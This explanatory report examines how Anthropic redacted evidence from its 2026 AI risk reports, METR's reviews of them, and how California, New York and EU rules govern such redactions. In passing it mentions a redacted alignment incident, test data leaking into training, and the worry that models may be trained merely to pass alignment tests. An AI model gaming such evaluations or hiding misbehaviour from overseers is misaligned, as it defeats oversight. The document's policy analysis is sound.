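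METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed with the conclusion because its own tests supported it and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field of research. METR would not have had the evidence from public use for a model that had never been released outside the company.

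Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in this section. But the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including the survey, Anthropic's internal research tests and its tracking of whether AI was speeding up research. Anthropic summarised some of this evidence, and METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was justified.

A marked redaction shows readers where something is missing, and a reviewer with the full copy can check whether the author had a good reason to remove it. If the author leaves evidence out of both versions, comparing them will not reveal the omission. An author can therefore reduce the number of redactions by writing a less informative report. The pilot report and the Opus 4.6 report both had visible redactions and gave fuller arguments for their conclusions than the section on automated research did.

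Anthropic privately gave METR further information about how employees used Opus 4.6 and what mistakes the model made, and METR thought this was meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. Anthropic was therefore not necessarily hiding bad news, and publishing some of this information might have strengthened its case. But readers could not tell whether the missing evidence was favourable. A list of the main evidence Anthropic had left out, with a reason for each item, would at least have given METR something to check.

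### How far readers can rely on the reviews

The reviews led Anthropic to improve its reports. METR classed a problem as significant if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and as critical if it was likely to change the report's main conclusion. METR found no critical problems. The table shows how many problems METR listed before and after Anthropic revised each report. For the May review, the second count reflects the changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

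| METR's review | Significant problems | Minor problems |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| March 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| May 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

In October 2025 METR published only the final version of its review, so readers could see how many problems there had been but not what all of them were. In 2026 it published both the first draft and the final version, and listed the changes. Publishing both is better because the first draft shows how well the developer assesses risk without help.

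Still, Anthropic had a lot of control over the process. It decided what to show METR and, under a nondisclosure agreement, read each review before publication. In October, METR understood this step as a way to prevent leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes to that review. In March, METR reworded one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. METR disclosed the change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

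Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of either 2026 review, but did not use it, even though the May review was quite critical. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared. Roche, by contrast, offered the Tamiflu reviewers an agreement whose existence would itself have been secret. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact confidential information but not block a review.

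A reviewer that needs the developer's permission to see the next report also has a reason to be gentle. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, which is evidence that this didn't happen here, but it has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating every time. The arrangement has not yet been tested in the harder case, where the reviewer thinks the risk is high and the developer wants to go ahead anyway. Unlike EMA, METR also can't overrule a redaction.

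METR acknowledged these limits when it published the October review. It said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that METR's practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. Such a developer could leave a damaging result out of both versions of its report and give false answers to the checklist. A few interviews might not expose this, especially if most employees had never heard of the result.

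METR's reviews are good evidence that Anthropic marked its redactions and described them fairly. They are weaker evidence that the figures behind those redactions were right, because METR often could not check them independently. A reviewer would need to search a developer's internal records to find evidence that the developer has not offered.

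## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and the dispute over its redacted evidence

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. METR, which read the private version, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A British parliamentary committee asked for METR's full text, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. The committee then asked for a confidential copy.

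### What Anthropic disclosed and redacted

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, covering February to July 2026. Its policy allowed it to redact text for several reasons, including intellectual property and public safety, as long as it marked every redaction.

Anthropic disclosed several things it could have withheld. SiliconANGLE reports that it revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. It also admitted that nobody at the company had noticed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, explains that this discovery made Anthropic's earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons look too favourable. Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

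In his newsletter article *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed, but had not expected Anthropic to admit to all of them. He added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version can't check.

Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review part of the report and published the criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude took 24 minutes and began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the text candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

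- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some of the company's tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

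Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account of the incident, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". It might describe the kind of task the model was doing, what went wrong and how staff found out, without identifying the systems involved. That would work unless even a bare description would help an attacker or a rival.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair. These criticisms are more credible than Claude's praise, because Anthropic trains Claude and would benefit from a favourable review. But a reader who knows only that an important incident is missing can't tell whether it would make the models look safer or more dangerous. Claude also called the choice of whether to raise the risk rating "genuinely contested" and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about it, which readers would not have learned from the final rating.

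### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The dispute with METR concerned a different part of the report, on AI that automates research. Anthropic rated this risk as low, but with less conviction than before, according to the security blog's commentary. Anthropic's best tests had saturated, meaning the models did so well that the tests could no longer measure their improvement.

Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That doesn't mean research became several times faster. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes that half ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

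Anthropic publicly concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

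METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its best guess, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" can't tell whether the company means 1.3 or 1.97, and probably wouldn't guess that Anthropic thought the true figure might be above two.

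Anthropic might have had a good competitive reason to withhold the indicator itself. The admission that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two seems less useful to a rival, since Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was making its research much faster. The phrase "about a factor of two, and possibly more" would have revealed nothing about how the company does its research.

Other published figures were just as imprecise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's September technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Both "at least 1.5" and "less than 2" are true of 1.97, but a reader would not arrive at that number from either phrase.

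### The terms of METR's access

Anthropic could have vetoed the review METR published on 20 October 2026 and those it published that spring. Different terms applied to METR's two publications of 5 November, a review of the section on automated research and a longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic could redact non-public information from either, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing text.

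These terms are close to what METR had asked for after its earlier reviews. But a right to redact is easier to use than a veto, because cutting passages attracts less attention than blocking a whole review. Anthropic let the earlier reviews be published almost unchanged but cut a lot from the November assessment.

One reason is that METR had seen much more this time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews, whereas METR had interviewed only one employee before publishing its first review in 2025. They also examined data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI.

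METR called this access "unprecedented". It covered measurements from different stages of training, the scores of unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Few companies would show an outsider this material if the outsider could publish all of it.

Anthropic invited METR to do the work but didn't pay for it. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press, Chan and Huamani (2026) explain that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation from AI companies. It does accept free use of their models, which in this case it used mostly to analyse data.

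### How METR estimated the acceleration

Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, could be slower or faster.

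The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025. If it has risen about twice as fast since then, Anthropic has been making roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier period | Range |
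|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of method | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | |

The result depends a good deal on the method. At 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have accelerated. METR offered two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when other developers' models were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, rival companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case including them could distort the comparison.

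The result also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one large jump, with the Mythos models, and otherwise progressed at its old pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9. Outsiders will be able to test those models if Anthropic releases them, but to calculate the rate of progress they would also need to know when Anthropic finished each model, which may be months before its release.

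METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

METR's "twice as fast" compares Anthropic's current progress with its earlier progress, while Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" compares its current research with what it could have done without AI. For example, suppose Anthropic is progressing at 2 units a year instead of 1, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit. Without the additional help from AI, progress would be 1.2 units a year, so that help speeds up progress by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

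But AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers in 2024 and 2025. If it made them 20% faster then, its total effect now is about 1.7 × 1.2, or 2. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's range.

| Progress compared with the earlier period | Speed-up from additional AI help | Total speed-up if AI already helped by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2.0 |
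| 3 times | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The 20% is an assumption, and the calculation treats faster research and faster-improving models as the same thing. METR's headline figure therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's August statement was wrong, but it does show that modest changes in the assumptions can move the result from below two to above two.

METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes its conclusion more credible. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating.

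### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table and notes in the text together covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove.

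Readers therefore know more than they would if the evidence had simply been blacked out, but they can't weigh it themselves. METR said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to put it together. When a redacted measurement has one clear meaning, readers lose relatively little if they trust the person who read it, but when the evidence is ambiguous, they also have to trust that person's interpretation.

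Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might stop progress from accelerating further. By his account, METR had found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop it. Outsiders can partly check the claim about past acceleration against public test scores, but the bottleneck analysis is about the future, and they must take it largely on trust. That analysis matters most to anyone deciding whether to slow AI development.

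Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He also read METR as implying that the full case for acceleration was stronger than the public one. He may be right, but the public version doesn't show this, because evidence can be very informative either by strengthening a conclusion or by limiting how confident anyone should be in it.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

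Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two views are compatible because the threshold is an early warning that should come before the danger.

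Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. After reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the threshold appeared to have already been crossed.

On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic amended the document for its planned share offering and told investors that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones.

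By November, Anthropic and its critics agreed that the company had met the threshold, but not on why or when. If current models were enough, Anthropic may have met it before publishing the August report. If the decision depended on future models, it matters when Anthropic began to expect them to be so useful. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but the public can't compare Anthropic's forecasts from August with those from November. Expectations can honestly change in three months, especially when progress is fast. METR had also said only that an earlier crossing was plausible.

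The date affects whether Anthropic's policy required an external review. If Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July, the August report could have met one of the policy's two conditions for an automatic review. The other condition was that the redactions be important enough. METR did review the section on automated research, but its review became public nearly three months after the report.

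### Parliament asks for the full assessment

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), he asked the company to supply the full version by 4 December or explain each redaction.

Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White gave one reason for all the redactions, which was that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called them serious and accepted that the redactions make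 it "hard for others to verify METR's work", but said the company was still assessing that trade-off.

Anthropic's position is more consistent than it may look. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and at the start of December he published an essay proposing a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. If faster progress is dangerous, publishing methods that would speed up every other developer could increase that danger. But lawmakers can't set a sensible limit without good evidence of how fast companies are progressing and what might slow them down, and some of the best evidence is in the passages Anthropic removed.

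Byrne replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He wrote that the committee needs evidence to judge the risks facing the country, and that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

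Byrne has the stronger argument on confidential access. A parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models, so reading the evidence would not help it compete. The evidence could still leak, and that risk would grow if legislatures in other countries also asked for copies. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting members read the document in a secure room instead of sending them a copy.

The committee might also need help understanding what it read, since even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on model safety, could advise the members if it had access too.

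The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the proposal and thinks Congress should see the full assessment and whatever else the company knows about the subject. Byrne has so far made only a request, asking Anthropic to provide the confidential copy by 11 December.

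## What AI laws and codes say about redacting safety documents

California's AI safety law lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't expressly give any official the right to demand that text. A New York law with almost the same rules takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers that sign a code of practice give the regulator a full report and publish at most a summary, without having to show what they left out. By early December 2026, no enforcement action over a redaction had become public under any of these laws.

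### California

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. *California SB 53* (2025) puts most duties on large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the capability thresholds it uses. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in certain kinds of incident. These include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control.

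A developer may make redactions that are necessary to:

- protect its trade secrets
- protect its cybersecurity
- protect public safety
- protect US national security
- comply with federal or state law.

The published version must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Anthropic's February report includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]" with a footnote citing public safety, which gives a justification but hardly describes what is missing. A developer that used such an entry in a document required by the Act would have to argue that even a general description was dangerous.

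Because a redaction must be necessary, a developer would struggle to justify removing a whole page to hide one laboratory method. But the Act does not require anyone to weigh the developer's interests against the public's, so a real trade secret can stay hidden however much readers would learn from it. California's general definition of a trade secret covers information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Much unpublished AI research would qualify. It is less clear whether an embarrassing test result would qualify if the developer wants to hide it mainly because it would put off customers.

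These rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act's transparency section. They cover a voluntary risk report only if the developer uses it to supply the information the Act requires. METR published its November assessment itself, so the rules did not require Anthropic to justify what it removed. However, large developers must follow their own frameworks, so a framework's promise to mark every redaction is legally enforceable.

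The Act also bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty applies to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The same limit applies when a developer fails to publish a compliant document, and a document with unjustified redactions would presumably not comply.

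It is unclear whether this ban covers Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2." The Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention automated research, so a claim about research speed may fall outside it. But if a developer's framework includes a threshold for research speed, a misleading claim about whether the developer has crossed it could be a misleading statement about compliance. Anthropic could answer that its wording matched its best estimate.

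No clause gives anyone the right to demand the unredacted text. The Attorney General could probably obtain it in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need reason to suspect a problem.

The state receives some information that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Martinez notes in a law review post that the right to redact covers only published documents. Developers therefore have no express right to black out parts of the summaries, but they decide what goes into them.

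Employees may be the most likely to challenge a redaction, because some of them have read the full text. The Act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the Act, they can tell the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the employer can't use a contract to stop them. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

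### New York

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and Attorney General, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. It also required them to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report of the audit.

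The governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text and removed both requirements. The effective date is 1 January 2027, according to the state's online legal code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

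New York's amended RAISE Act allows redactions on the same grounds as California's law. As in California, developers must describe and justify their redactions, keep the unredacted text for five years, and avoid false or misleading statements. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

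New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act rules out private lawsuits and has no whistleblower section of its own. Developers will send the summaries about internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and will need that office's agreement to send them less often than every three months.

Like California's Act, the amended text gives no official an express right to the unredacted copy. But the new office can add reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and it might use this power to ask for redacted passages. Without such a rule, higher fines may achieve little, because officials who never see the redacted passages will seldom know when to seek a fine.

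### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones. Developers can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply. The Commission describes the code's chapter on safety and security as relevant only to a small number of companies. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that it would sign the code, and Meta announced that it would not.

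Signatories write a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards. They must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to the report by the time they put the model on the market. They may redact it only if a national security law requires them to. The AI Office can accept the report up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report. For their most capable models, signatories must generally update the report at least every six months.

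Commercial secrecy is therefore no reason to keep a passage from the AI Office. The code gives examples of closely guarded information that a report might need to contain, such as scaling laws that suggest new ways to make models more capable. Scaling laws describe how performance grows with computing power and data. Signatories also keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, test results and safeguards for at least 10 years after release, and must supply them on request.

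The main gap is that a developer may not have to produce a Model Report for a model it uses only for its own research, because the report is due when a model goes on the market. California and New York at least require summaries of the risks from internal use.

The public gets much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they don't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level. Companies can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, a broader category than California's "trade secrets". The code doesn't require them to mark or justify what they removed. EMA reviews redactions to drug trial reports before publication,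 but the code doesn't require the AI Office to do the same for these summaries.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials and others who help apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The developer may then have the only lasting copy, as a company may after SEC staff return or destroy its full contract.

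People in the EU can ask the Commission for documents it holds, under access rules much like EMA's. A strong enough public interest in disclosure can again outweigh a company's commercial interests. But if disclosure would harm public security, the Commission must refuse, however strong the public interest.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

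### One redaction under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer releases a model in February 2027, when New York's Act will be in force. The developer has promised in its framework to apply stronger safeguards to any model that scores 50% or more on a test of planning a biological attack. The model scores 44% on the standard test and 52% when testers give it specialised software. In its American transparency report, the developer publishes the 44%, concludes that the model is below the threshold and replaces the 52% with "[test result redacted for public safety]".

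| | California | New York | EU, if the developer signed the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The 44%, the conclusion and a marked redaction | The same | At most a summary, possibly with neither score and no mark |
| What an authority receives without asking | A summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, which may not mention the 52% | The same | The full Model Report, including the 52% |
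| Who can formally object | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The developer has a good case for hiding the name of the software, because the name could help an attacker. Its case for hiding that the model passed the threshold in one test is much weaker, because this is what readers most need to know. The developer might reply that even this would tell attackers that the right software makes the model more dangerous. It could still warn readers that a result under other conditions did not support its conclusion.

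The conclusion may also be misleading. The good-faith exemption might protect the developer if the framework counts only the standard test, or if the developer reasonably believed that attackers could not get the software. The Attorney General would have a stronger case if the developer's own staff thought the 52% was the more realistic result. An employee who had seen both scores could alert the Attorney General, but an outside analyst could only complain about the gap.

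A more cautious developer might leave out the 52% result without marking the omission, as Anthropic did with some evidence in its February report. California and New York require only summaries of test results, so the developer could argue that summarising is not redacting. The ban on misleading statements would still apply, but nobody outside the company would have a reason to ask about the missing result.

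In the EU, the AI Office would see the 52% and could question the developer's conclusion. It could ask for more documents, run its own tests on the model and, if the risk were serious enough, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But its officials could not simply publish the figure. If a journalist asked for the Model Report, the Commission would probably withhold the passage on public security grounds. The journalist could complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

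The developer would probably sell the same model in all three places, so each set of rules could make up for some of the others' weaknesses. Analysts who noticed the redaction in the American report could ask the AI Office to check whether the hidden result was consistent with the public conclusion. The AI Office would have the text it needed to do so, but the analysts might never hear the answer.

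### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026).

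The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

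The roadmap is the only item on this list that a company has promised to announce. A company could keep every promise on the list without publishing its auditor's findings or even a redacted summary of them, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

California's Act may make a little of this work public. If an auditor helps assess the catastrophic risk from a new model, the developer's transparency report must summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The report must also summarise the results of the developer's assessments, but it need not include the auditor's opinion of them.

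An auditor that can read internal records could still improve safety by finding problems that the company then fixes. But readers would learn less than they do from METR's published reviews, and an auditor that the company pays and can replace has more reason to be lenient.

People in the audit business have criticised the lack of rules for this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers would benefit from rules that favoured established firms, but without a minimum standard, a company could easily choose the least demanding auditor.

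### Enforcement so far

The lack of public enforcement over redactions is weak evidence that developers have redacted properly. New York's Act has not taken effect, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. California's Act has been in force for eleven months, but the state does not routinely see the redacted text.

The most prominent dispute, between Anthropic and the British parliamentary committee, falls outside all three sets of rules. Liam Byrne can't use California's Act to obtain METR's full assessment, and the EU's code commits Anthropic to giving information to the AI Office, not to a British committee.

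From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must report each year on what employees have disclosed under the Act's whistleblower rules. The reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so they may show that employees have complained without revealing which company they work for.

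## What the cases share and where AI reports differ

In every case so far, a company or fund with something to lose from disclosure had a say in what outsiders could read. Outsiders learned most when someone other than that company or fund had the full text and could release or discuss it. AI risk reports are harder to check than most of the other documents, because few authorities have a right to the full text and later events may never expose a false claim. Some of the redacted information could also help attackers, a problem virologists faced in 2011 with two papers on bird flu.

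| | Who holds the full copy? | Who decides what to remove? | Can outsiders see the cut and the reason? | Can anyone test the claim later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports at EMA | The company and EMA | The company proposes, and EMA rules on commercial redactions | Yes, but not the company's full justification | Yes, in new trials |
| Trial reports at the FDA | The company and the FDA | The company proposes, and the FDA decides, subject to the courts | Yes, with a broad legal reason | Yes, in new trials |
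| FDA rejection letters | The company and the FDA | The company, through its press releases, until 2025; now the FDA | Not from a press release; a published letter shows the cuts | Only against the letter, if the FDA publishes it |
| Contracts filed with the SEC | The businesses that signed; the SEC if it asks | The company that files | Yes, with a standard statement | Partly, from accounts and the other party's filings |
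| Hidden shareholdings | The manager and the SEC | The manager asks, and the SEC rules | A checkbox since 2023, without a reason | Yes, once the secrecy ends |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic and the reviewers it invites | Anthropic | Yes for marked redactions; no for evidence left out of both versions | Partly, for public models |

### Who is owed the full copy

A company that wants to sell a drug has to give regulators the trial results. Anthropic gives METR its unredacted reports by choice and could stop. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to the drug rules, but it requires a full report only once a model goes on the market.

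When an authority stops receiving unredacted documents, companies may redact more, as they did with their contracts after the SEC's 2019 reform. Some of the extra redactions probably protected real secrets, but the SEC's staff no longer see the redacted text unless they ask for it.

A right to the full copy achieves little if the authority doesn't use it or can't talk about what it has read. The EMA had never asked for the full reports of some Tamiflu trials, and until 2025 the FDA generally kept its rejection letters secret.

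METR has no legal right to see any material, but it has been able to say more publicly than the FDA could about those letters. In May, METR (2026) said that it did not think part of Anthropic's risk report adequately supported its conclusion. The AI Office has a right to the full text but must keep most of it confidential. EMA can demand the document, overrule the redactions and publish the result, but nobody can yet do all three with an AI risk report.

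### Standard forms and agreed measures

The standard structure of clinical study reports let the Tamiflu reviewers spot what Roche had left out. Anthropic's policy lists the topics its risk reports must cover, but AI developers have no common format that requires them to report the same tests in the same way. If a report doesn't mention a test, a reader can't tell whether the developer left out the result or never ran the test.

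Developers could agree on a common outline fairly quickly, but agreeing on what to measure will take longer. Trial reports also had a common outline, yet the dispute over Tamiflu and pneumonia continued after they were published because no trial had defined pneumonia. Many claims about AI risk have the same problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

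Anthropic and METR both estimated Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, but they used different baselines. Publishing all the evidence would have helped readers understand both estimates, but they would still have been estimates of different things.

A standard adopted too early could also require tests that soon stop working. Anthropic's best tests of automated research had already stopped working by August. A rule on what to report about any test, such as the method, the number of attempts and the results left out, would probably last longer than a list of required tests.

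### Whether events expose a false claim

Doctors and patients notice side effects, and payments under a secret contract end up in the company's accounts. But the facts can still take a long time to emerge. Results from a randomised trial of Tamiflu in critically ill flu patients came out in 2026, 27 years after the FDA approved the drug, and the trial meant to confirm that eteplirsen works ran late.

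The central claim of a risk report could take far longer to confirm. If a developer claims that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1% a year, it would take about 300 years without one to support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true chance were exactly 1% a year, the probability of seeing no catastrophe would fall to 5% only after that long. This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same as the models change. A catastrophe would be the clearest proof that the claim was false.

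Smaller failures can expose a mistake sooner, as the gap in Anthropic's classifier did. They are the closest AI equivalent of drug side effects, but often only the developer can see them. A patient who falls ill can tell a doctor independent of the drug company, whereas the public may learn that a model misbehaved inside an AI company only if the company reports it. Anthropic's August report redacted one such incident completely.

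### Studying a model before it is out of date

Tamiflu's active ingredient has not changed since 1999, so trials from the 1990s were still worth reading when the reviewers got the full reports in 2013. AI models change much faster. Anthropic stopped adding evidence to its pilot report on 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October. METR's review, published on 5 November 2026, assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. If a journalist sued for the evidence and waited more than five years for a final ruling, as Seife did, the models it covered would probably have few users left by then.

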